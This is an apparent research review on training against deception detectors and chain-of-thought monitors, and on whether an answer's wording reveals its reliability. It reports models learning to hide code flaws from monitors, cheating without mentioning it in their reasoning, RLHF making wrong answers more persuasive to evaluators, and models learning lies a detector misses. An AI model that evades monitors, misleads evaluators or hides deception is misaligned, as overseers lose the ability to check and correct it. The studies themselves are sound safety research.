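AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should train on detectors at all. Most of this dispute concerns probes and monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the classic objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, because developers need the other signals to detect misbehaviour.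 John Wentworth, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, objects even to training on outputs, since this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Wentworth would prefer to write the desired aims directly into a model, once researchers understand its internals well enough.

Nanda replies that all training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour and forbid it for internals. Internals might even reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Bronson Schoen answers that developers need something left to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the reasoning and internals behind it, but one who trains on internals has nothing deeper to inspect. Nanda responds that internals are not a single signal, and that other tools may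 still work if simple probes fail. Schoen also fears that companies will adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes concealment, when the burden should be on them to show that it doesn't.

Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues did their work, defends the practice in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It concedes that the naive method of adjusting a model directly through a probe teaches the model to evade the probe, but argues that running the probe on a frozen copy of the model has held up. It proposes lightweight tools for training and different, more intensive ones for testing. Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer, but it acknowledges that the most successful tools may fail together because they share an assumption about how models represent information.

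Steven Byrnes agrees in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that the usual form of this training is dangerous, but thinks that human brains do something similar safely. On this account, rewards based on people's thoughts change what they want, while their beliefs still depend on what they observe. Copying this would require separating a language model's beliefs from its desires, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

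*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on several dissimilar detectors and keeping others out of training. It cites an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to hide flaws in code. When trained against a monitor that checked only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws, and when trained against a monitor of the reasoning, it argued that the flaws were harmless. With both monitors in place, it could not use its reasoning to hide flaws better without setting off the reasoning monitor. The essay also repeats Josh Levy's criticism of a well-known OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitor checked the reasoning but not the actions, so the cheating may have been unusually easy to conceal.

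These experiments are too few to settle the question. About 25 researchers met in February 2026 to agree on standards for deception detectors. They considered robustness to training important but not ready to be a requirement for every paper, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026).

### Where the sides part

Five questions divide those who expect tells to vanish from those who don't:

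1. **Does wording carry any information about truth?** If true and false answers read alike, training has no reliability tell to destroy, and only authorship tells are at stake. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted suggest that there is some information, but not much.
2. **What does ordinary preference training do to it?** Raters who dislike doubt may make hedges rarer, but what matters is whether the hedges that remain still point to errors.
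3. **Does a direct penalty cure the fault or hide it?** Cundy and Gleave expect this to depend on the detector and the limits on drift. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz expect some concealment even when behaviour improves, and consider the loss of the detector too high a price.
4. **Who wins the contest between detectors and disguises?** A humanizer needs only one version that passes. A detector's designer can retrain, pool many texts from one source, or wait.
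5. **Are planted marks different?** A developer can spread a watermark over many word choices and keep the key secret, so that a writer can't see what to remove. But a thorough paraphrase may destroy the pattern without the writer ever finding it, and a watermark that survives is evidence of where a text came from, not of whether it is true.

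## Does the wording of an answer say anything about its reliability?

Wording can reveal an error only if the model's internal state is different when it has the information to answer than when it is guessing, and that difference affects what it writes.

The first condition fails when a model has learned a falsehood the same way it learns facts. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two small open models 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from using the name in the prompt and measured how far its predictions shifted. A large shift meant the answer came from a learned association. For example, a model trained on many texts that mention Obama and Chicago together may give Chicago as his birthplace. A small shift meant the model was guessing, as when it supplies a birthplace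 for someone it has learned nothing about.

Detectors that rely on one model's internal signals separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors caused by false associations. The model produces its wording from the same internal state, so a reader of the text should do no better. Association errors made up about 1% of the model's errors on subjects with few Wikipedia readers, but 29% on the most popular ones. When trained to decline, the model learned to refuse 82% of the questions on which it had guessed, but only 33% of those on which it had made an association error.

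*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested falsehoods that researchers had planted in models by training them on synthetic documents that presented the falsehoods as true. It reports that an internal probe classed some of these falsehoods as genuine knowledge, even in a version of the test meant to make them easier to spot. In those cases, the model has no doubt about the falsehood to express in its answer.

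The second condition fails when a model is uncertain but writes as if it were not. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the doubt that three models expressed with how much the meaning of their answers varied when they were asked the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on a second and 0.05 on a third. The lowest figure is probably partly an artefact. Llama declined to answer 43% of the questions in that set, and the measure counts a model that always replies "I don't know" as certain because its answers never vary.

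Ji and colleagues also found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls how much doubt the model expresses. Shifting the activity along this direction made answers more tentative or more assertive. When they adjusted it so that expressed doubt matched the model's actual uncertainty, Llama's confident errors fell from 32% of answers to 22%, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Training could therefore turn expressed doubt up or down without changing what the model knows.

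### Hedges and tone

Hedges are the best-measured cue. The AUROC of 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found is close to guessing, and their experiment helps explain why. In half of the prompts, they removed a detail that the question needed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise picked an interpretation and answered. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22% to 27%, which could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

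An emphatic tone was no more useful as a warning. Only 2% of the wrong answers used words such as "definitely", and nearly all the other unhedged ones were plain or mildly qualified statements. Hedging also varied between models. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%, so a reader used to one model could misjudge another.

Ji and colleagues found expressed doubt more informative, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.76 across three models and three sets of questions. But they averaged another model's ratings of the doubt in several answers to each question, so someone reading a single answer has less information.

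Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, show that a model may leave much of its doubt unexpressed until prompted. They asked two models trivia questions in about ten paraphrases each, with varied instructions and sampling settings. For 36% of the questions that the models initially got wrong, they never gave a correct answer and never expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues call these cases confabulations. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell to 4%, because the models now expressed doubt at least once on most of these questions. Counting a single expression of doubt in many attempts is a lenient test, but the result suggests that the models often had some indication that they didn't know the answer.

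Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to questions on which the model had at some point admitted doubt. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed 31% of those questions and 50% of the remaining confabulations, although results varied widely between detectors. A detector can therefore do well in an evaluation largely by flagging errors that the model would have admitted if asked. Detectors that used verbal signals were the worst at catching confabulations, partly because the definition of a confabulation excludes any question on which the model ever voiced doubt.

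Kim and colleagues also point out that as models learn to admit ignorance, most of their remaining errors are confident ones. Greater honesty could therefore make hedges a weaker sign of error, even if the model is never trained against hedging.

### Confident fabrication in code

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 270 impossible programming requests and 91 close variants that could be fulfilled. Some of the impossible requests named a software package that does not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 6,137 responses, using a note on why each impossible request was impossible. On the impossible requests, 54% of the responses were fabrications and 31% were refusals. The rest were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package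 name.

Confident fabrication, meaning complete code with no caveat, was the most common kind of fabrication in every model and accounted for 66% of the total. In another 19%, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are approximate because the judge and a human agreed on the kind of fabrication in only 67% of the cases they both labelled.

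Models with lower fabrication rates tended to attach warnings to a larger share of their fabrications. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.46, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the two oldest models, 4% of fabrications carried a warning, compared with 29% in the three models that fabricated least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice an impossible request and only later learn to refuse it.

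The correlation compares models with each other, so it does not show that a hedged answer from any one model is more reliable. Every hedged response in this count was a fabrication, and Dasu and colleagues did not count caveats in sound answers, so the likelihood ratio is unknown. It may be high for this kind of warning, because the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 possible requests, so false warnings that a request was impossible seem to have been rare. "This package may not exist" is also much more specific than "I think". But four in five fabrications came without such a warning.

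Confident fabrications were typically shorter than refusals and hedged fabrications, with a median length of 2,239 characters, compared with 2,953 for refusals and 3,011 for hedged fabrications. A confident answer doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the request. The difference is of little practical use, because a reader can recognize a refusal without measuring it, and medians don't show how far the lengths overlap.

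Specific detail was no sign of reliability either. When asked about a nonexistent package, dotenv-vault-lite, the largest model supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Other fabrications included a version number, a troubleshooting table and an invented quotation from an Intel manual. Real documentation also contains such details, so they probably do little to distinguish fabricated answers from sound ones, although the study did not count them in sound answers.

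None of these studies measured vague attribution, such as "experts say". The fabrications that Dasu and colleagues describe tend to name a source. One model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which they note removes the reader's reason to check whether it exists. Another credited an imaginary algorithm to a mix of real and invented authors. A reader who looks only for vague attribution would miss both.

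The request was often a better guide to reliability than the wording of the response. Models fabricated in 94% of responses when asked for nonexistent packages in npm, the JavaScript package registry, but in 14% when the package name was misspelled. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the model explained 15%. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models got 57% of specialist questions wrong and 34% of general ones. That gap is about as wide as the one between hedged and unhedged answers, but every question was either specialist or general, while only about one answer in six contained a hedge. Some of the specialist questions came from a benchmark designed to mislead, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

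### What reasoning adds and hides

Models that reason step by step before answering give a reader more text to judge, and several studies have found signs of error in its wording. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that wrong mathematical explanations contained more tentative words such as "might" and phrases such as "I think" and "I realize", while correct ones contained more causal language. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found more hedges and "thinking" markers in the wrong responses of two reasoning models. It compared right and wrong responses to the same question, so question difficulty cannot account for the difference in thinking markers.

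*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all the reasoning models tested. Some long responses fail because they reach the length limit, but the pattern also held well below it. Question difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since a hard problem tends to produce both more text and more errors. In the code study, however, the confident fabrications were the short responses, so a rule about length that works for one kind of task can be wrong for another.

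Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, combine such cues in a detector called TRACT. It samples ten reasoning traces for a question and scores them on eleven textual features. One feature, the hedge slope, measures whether hedging increases as the reasoning goes on. TRACT counts the hedging words in each step and fits a straight line to the counts, with position measured as a fraction of the trace. For a four-step trace with 0, 0, 1 and 2 hedges, the slope is 2.8. Reversing the order changes the slope to −2.8, although the total number of hedges is the same. TRACT treats only the rising pattern as a sign of error, on the theory that the model is losing confidence.

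Other features track whether step lengths become more erratic, whether one trace is far longer than the rest, and how much vocabulary the traces share at their midpoints and ends. The idea is that incorrect reasoning is less consistent, both within a trace and between traces.

To test whether detectors respond to the reasoning or just to the final answer, Zollicoffer and colleagues replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. TRACT's AUROC then ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 across twenty combinations of model and benchmark. Two other detectors, which measure disagreement among final answers, scored exactly 0.5 throughout because the answers were now all the same.

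TRACT shows that reasoning text can carry information about errors, but the wording of a single trace does not contain all of it. On a mathematics benchmark, a group of features based mostly on shared vocabulary reached 0.80 alone, but a person with only one trace cannot check for shared vocabulary. The group that includes the hedge slope and step lengths did best on a causal reasoning test, where it reached 0.66. The meaning of the cues also depends on style. A question may show confusion in a terse trace but be part of a careful explanation in flowing prose. TRACT therefore gives questions and shared vocabulary almost no weight when steps average about 28 words.

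Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that reasoning can also make errors harder to detect. In their first experiment, they asked models multiple-choice questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, then tested how well the probability a model assigned to its answer predicted whether the answer was right.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without → with reasoning | AUROC without → with reasoning |
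|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed exam questions | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, science questions | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, mixed exam questions | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

With reasoning, the models made fewer errors but gave the remaining ones nearly as much probability as their correct answers. Once a model has produced an argument for a conclusion, it assigns that conclusion high probability even when the argument is bad. Users are probably still better off with reasoning, because on these benchmarks errors fell by half or more while the AUROC fell by less than 0.1.

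Cheng and colleagues tested probabilities, internal states, self-ratings and consistency between answers as cues. They did not test hedges or tone, so their results don't show that reasoning changes the wording of errors. The results also don't contradict TRACT, which analyzes the reasoning, not the model's confidence in its final answer. Detectors that compare repeated answers held up better than those that use internal states or self-ratings.

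Two later papers try to recover the signal from the reasoning. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) found that including the reasoning sometimes made internal detectors worse, and argues that irrelevant variation in style can obscure evidence about the answer. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) therefore filters out noisy steps based on how strongly the final answer attends to each one.

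### What readers go by

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge answers from their wording. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. Still, one would expect scores this low if readers had little besides the wording to judge by and the wording was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

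A second experiment varied the explanations. People trusted answers much less when they began with "I am not sure" than when they began with "I am sure", so they respond to hedges in the right direction. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence, with no reliable difference. Readers who trust longer answers more would do especially badly with reasoning models, whose long responses are more often wrong.

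Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrasing happened to match the model's internal confidence. Among these, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. So readers can use expressed doubt when it is accurate, though it didn't help them answer the questions correctly themselves.

Newer studies find that people have particular trouble when the model is wrong. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when an AI assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. They were also slightly more confident in their answers when it was wrong, perhaps because those questions had tempting wrong answers. Inconsistencies in the assistant's explanation lowered their confidence but did not make them more accurate. *Not Too Short,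 Not Too Long* (2026) also found that people judged correct responses far more accurately than incorrect ones. Their accuracy was highest for medium-length responses, reaching 81% when the model was right.

Users say they rely on both prior knowledge and style to spot errors in AI answers. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), one participant noticed ChatGPT's errors on topics they had already researched. Another sometimes suspected an error because "that was a weird way to say it". Prior knowledge gives a reader something to compare the claim with, while odd phrasing may only be a sign that an AI wrote the answer.

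A model's explanation of whether a claim is supported can lead people to make more mistakes when they check it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People given the passages judged about as well as people given the whole document, and did so faster. People given the explanations were also quick, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes. Long answers seemed to make this over-reliance worse.

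## Does training for human approval remove the cues people rely on?

Preference training can remove a sign of unreliability that nobody meant to target, because raters with little time judge partly by appearances. They tend to prefer answers that don't contradict themselves or admit doubt, so training makes contradictions and admissions of doubt rarer. The reward rises whether the model fixes the error behind a contradiction or only hides the contradiction.

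### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They compared models before and after this training (RLHF) on two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. APPS is a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

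For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. They could consult the passage but did not have time to read all of it. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The training used automatic stand-ins for human judgement. One reward model for the reading task was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages. A more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

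| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain that row's result. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators caught 59% of these errors before RLHF and 35% after. Their overall error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. Approval rose by much less than the evaluators' error rate, so they must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

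The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 before training and writing slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors judging the model's output after RLHF.

### What changed in the answers

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had subtler logical gaps. Both versions invented evidence, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example about open-access publishing, the trained model presented made-up economic statistics as quotations, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Both versions introduced their choice with "I think", so the hedge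 survived training in this case.

After training for human approval, the model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

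Wen and colleagues measured the complexity of the programs, but their account of the arguments relies on evaluators' comments and selected examples. That account does not show how often each cue appeared in right and wrong answers, so readers cannot calculate likelihood ratios. Some of the lost cues are also features of the reasoning more than the wording. Probing the model's internal activity did not make up for the lost cues. The method had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

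### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the reading experiment left the model little to learn except how to mislead.

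In the code, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but never the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The model being trained saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the cut stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. In their reruns of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

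They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both models. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

This rerun covered one of the three settings, involved no human evaluators, and changed several things at once. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing information but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the story produced most of the improvement. They add that "reward hacking" had already disappeared in this version, meaning accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. But a model that grows more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat would also pass that test, and this is roughly what the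 original paper reported.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that judges in earlier experiments on AI debate had also worked without the story. They said that popular training software often truncates texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They also said they had not instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen's paper never mentioned these restrictions, and that the judges in the debate experiments had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

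The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Real raters do approve claims they haven't checked, but no developer would choose to train a model mostly on questions it has no way of answering.

### What is left of the claim

The reading experiment still supports the narrower claim that if the reward can't track the truth and the model can't find it, training makes errors more convincing, even to people who have the source in front of them. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which made the models more accurate and their errors far less likely to mislead evaluators. This fits the view that the damage comes from a reward that doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers. It is unknown how often ordinary RLHF has this problem.

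The programming result is better supported. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. The reward also matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

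Nobody showed the rerun's remaining errors to people, so it is also unclear whether those errors became harder to spot. If they did, by as much as in the original experiment with the same kind of reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept would rise from 46.7% to 70.2%. But wrong answers would fall from 51 to 28 in every 100, so evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from 24. They would be slightly better off overall, although their own judgement would be much less useful.

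### The preference for confident wording

Other researchers have studied how raters and reward models treat hedges, which Wen and colleagues did not count. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) questioned nine models available in 2023, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude. Only 5% of answers to plain questions expressed certainty or doubt. When the models were prompted to express one or the other, they expressed certainty more often. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers that expressed doubt, so the phrases gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

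In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it opened with a plain statement. When it opened with doubt, about 90% chose to look the answer up. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the point beyond English.

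Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence to RLHF and found that the people who supply its preference data are biased against uncertain answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes their test of reward models, which scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave negative scores to ones that expressed doubt. RLHF therefore pushes models towards plain statements. That may be why only 2% of the wrong answers collected by Sadi and colleagues used words such as "definitely", which a plain statement doesn't need to gain the reader's trust.

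Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same preference for numerical confidence. When they attached random confidence scores to two copies of an answer, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also reported high confidence more often after preference training.

Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model on examples where high confidence counted in favour of good answers and against bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

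The bias persists in newer reward models. In tests by Fein and colleagues, five models penalized hedges, including the one that then led a standard ranking. The researchers also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. An ideal reward model would prefer high confidence only when the answer was right, but among the models tested, the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness was 0.35 at best.

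Fein and colleagues then removed the component of each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers. The corrected reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. So the reward models already had the information needed to reward hedging selectively, but a general bias against hedging had masked it. The researchers did not train a language model on the corrected scores for hedging, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

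### From the reward model to the trained model

Training a model with a reward model that penalizes hedging does not necessarily make it more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the five reward models that had penalized hedging. After 600 steps with a KL penalty, its stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions had not changed. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.72. Meta had already tuned this model for chat, so it may have learned the bias earlier, and longer training might have had more effect.

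The result changed when they added a charge for length, a common remedy for wordy answers. The reward became

score from the reward model − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a hedge of ten tokens costs 0.8 points.

| | No length charge | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
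| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Errors became more common, and the sign that pointed to them became weaker. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one feature shifts the training pressure to others that the reward model scores highly, in this case confidence. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores and the length of answers would have thought the remedy harmless. Reward models may apply similar pressure without an explicit penalty. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models, trained not to favour long answers, give lower scores to wordy correct answers.

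A model's confidence can also change in the probabilities it assigns to its words, which readers don't see. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions tuned for chat. On 22,267 factual questions, the tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but in the three models tested without it, the tuned versions still gave 4 to 14 times as many of these answers as the base versions. The tuning included both imitation of example answers and preference training, so either or both could have caused the remaining increase.

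The tuned models were more confident about their right answers as well as their wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, the share of right answers with a probability above 95% rose from 18% to 61%, and the share of wrong ones rose from 0.4% to 13%. A probability above 95% therefore became much weaker evidence that an answer was right, with its likelihood ratio falling from about 44 to 5. A probability below 95% became stronger evidence that an answer was wrong, with its likelihood ratio rising from 1.2 to 2.2. The same pattern held for all five models.

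The decline was clearer for detectors that compare repeated answers. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of one such method fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. They also sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently got wrong, and in 68% of these cases the model gave the same invented name again. When a model repeats a false answer this consistently, it may have little uncertainty left for its wording to reveal.

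Tuning can also push the same feature in opposite directions in different developers' models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports this for em dashes, a sign of AI authorship. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words before chat tuning and none after, while OpenAI's tuned models used up to 14. The Llama comparison rests on only about four dashes in ten essays, but the gap between the two companies' models is wide.

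Preference training does not always make hedging rarer. Hedging became more common in the image-describing model that learned from another language model's preferences, but *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* does not count hedges separately for true and false descriptions. If the new hedges were split equally between the two, a hedge would be a less useful sign to readers that a description is false.

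## Does a penalty remove the fault or only its mark?

Preference training can weaken signs of unreliability by accident, but developers can also penalize them deliberately. Cundy and Gleave ran the first large-scale experiment on such penalties with a lie detector. Some of the models they trained were mostly honest, while others lied in more than 90% of their answers.

### How the detector entered the training

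The experiment uses 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, an AI assistant's instructions contain several facts, including at least one it might have a reason to hide, and a user asks about them. For example, an entertainment app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Every conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In this example, the truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds, correctly, that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the facts in the conversation, so nobody has to guess what the model intended.

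Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to build the detector and kept another 5% for the final test. The detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It uses the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at the end of an answer. Its AUROC was 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the threshold, it could catch from about 35% of lies, with almost no false alarms, to 99.8%, with false alarms on a quarter of the truthful answers.

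The other 58,500 conversations became training data, and the detector's only job was to help label them. Each answer had a reward: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. A simulated rater then chose between the two answers, with

P(truth preferred) = exp(*R*ₜᵣᵤₜₕ) / (exp(*R*ₜᵣᵤₜₕ) + exp(*R*ₗᵢₑ)).

By this formula an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie beats it 12% of the time.

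Cundy and Gleave first trained Llama to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it further in one of two ways. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours those that a reward model scores above the group's average. This is on-policy training, because the model learns from its own answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is off-policy, because it trains the model directly on the labelled pairs without scoring the model's own answers.

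The test measured lying and the signs of lying separately. GPT-4o judged whether each new answer was a lie, and agreed with human judges 91% of the time. To measure the signs, Cundy and Gleave fed the new answers to the original Llama and ran the detector on that model's internal activity. Because the original model had not changed, a lower score could only come from the text of the answers. The experiment therefore tracks whether a lie is still detectable from the text, even though the detector reads a model's internal activity.

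The detector's output depends on meaning as well as wording. When the researchers added negations that made a lie true, the detector's estimate that it was a lie dropped from above 0.9999 to almost zero. It also detected the same lie in Russian and in verse. But the researchers managed to write a lie by hand that scored only 0.07, so wording does affect the result.

### What a lie earns

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, an average lie earns

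(−1) × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*.

Telling the truth always gets a reward of 1, so it has a higher average reward than lying once *t* is above one third. By this calculation, even a poor detector should make a model honest.

In fact, lying prevailed under GRPO whenever the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. The simplified calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which lies the detector will miss. A model that learns to tell only those lies earns a reward of 2 every time, regardless of what the average lie earns.

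| Lies the detector caught | Training | Earnings of an average lie | Pairs in which raters preferred the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | GRPO | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| 82% | DPO | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| 57% | GRPO | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |

In the last row, the raters preferred the truth in 62% of the pairs, but 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. Training led the model to produce the kind of lie the raters liked best almost all the time, rather than match their average preference.

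The detector's accuracy matters so much because it determines how many successful lies the training data contain. A detector that catches 57% of lies leaves about 25,000 undetected among the 58,500 pairs, and one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. With so few examples, the reward model hardly learns what distinguishes undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave checked this with a second reward model trained on the true rewards. It recognized about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70%, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Between those two settings, the share of lies in the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to 25%. They doubt that the reward model's failure to recognize undetected lies can explain such a large drop by itself, and they don't offer a full explanation.

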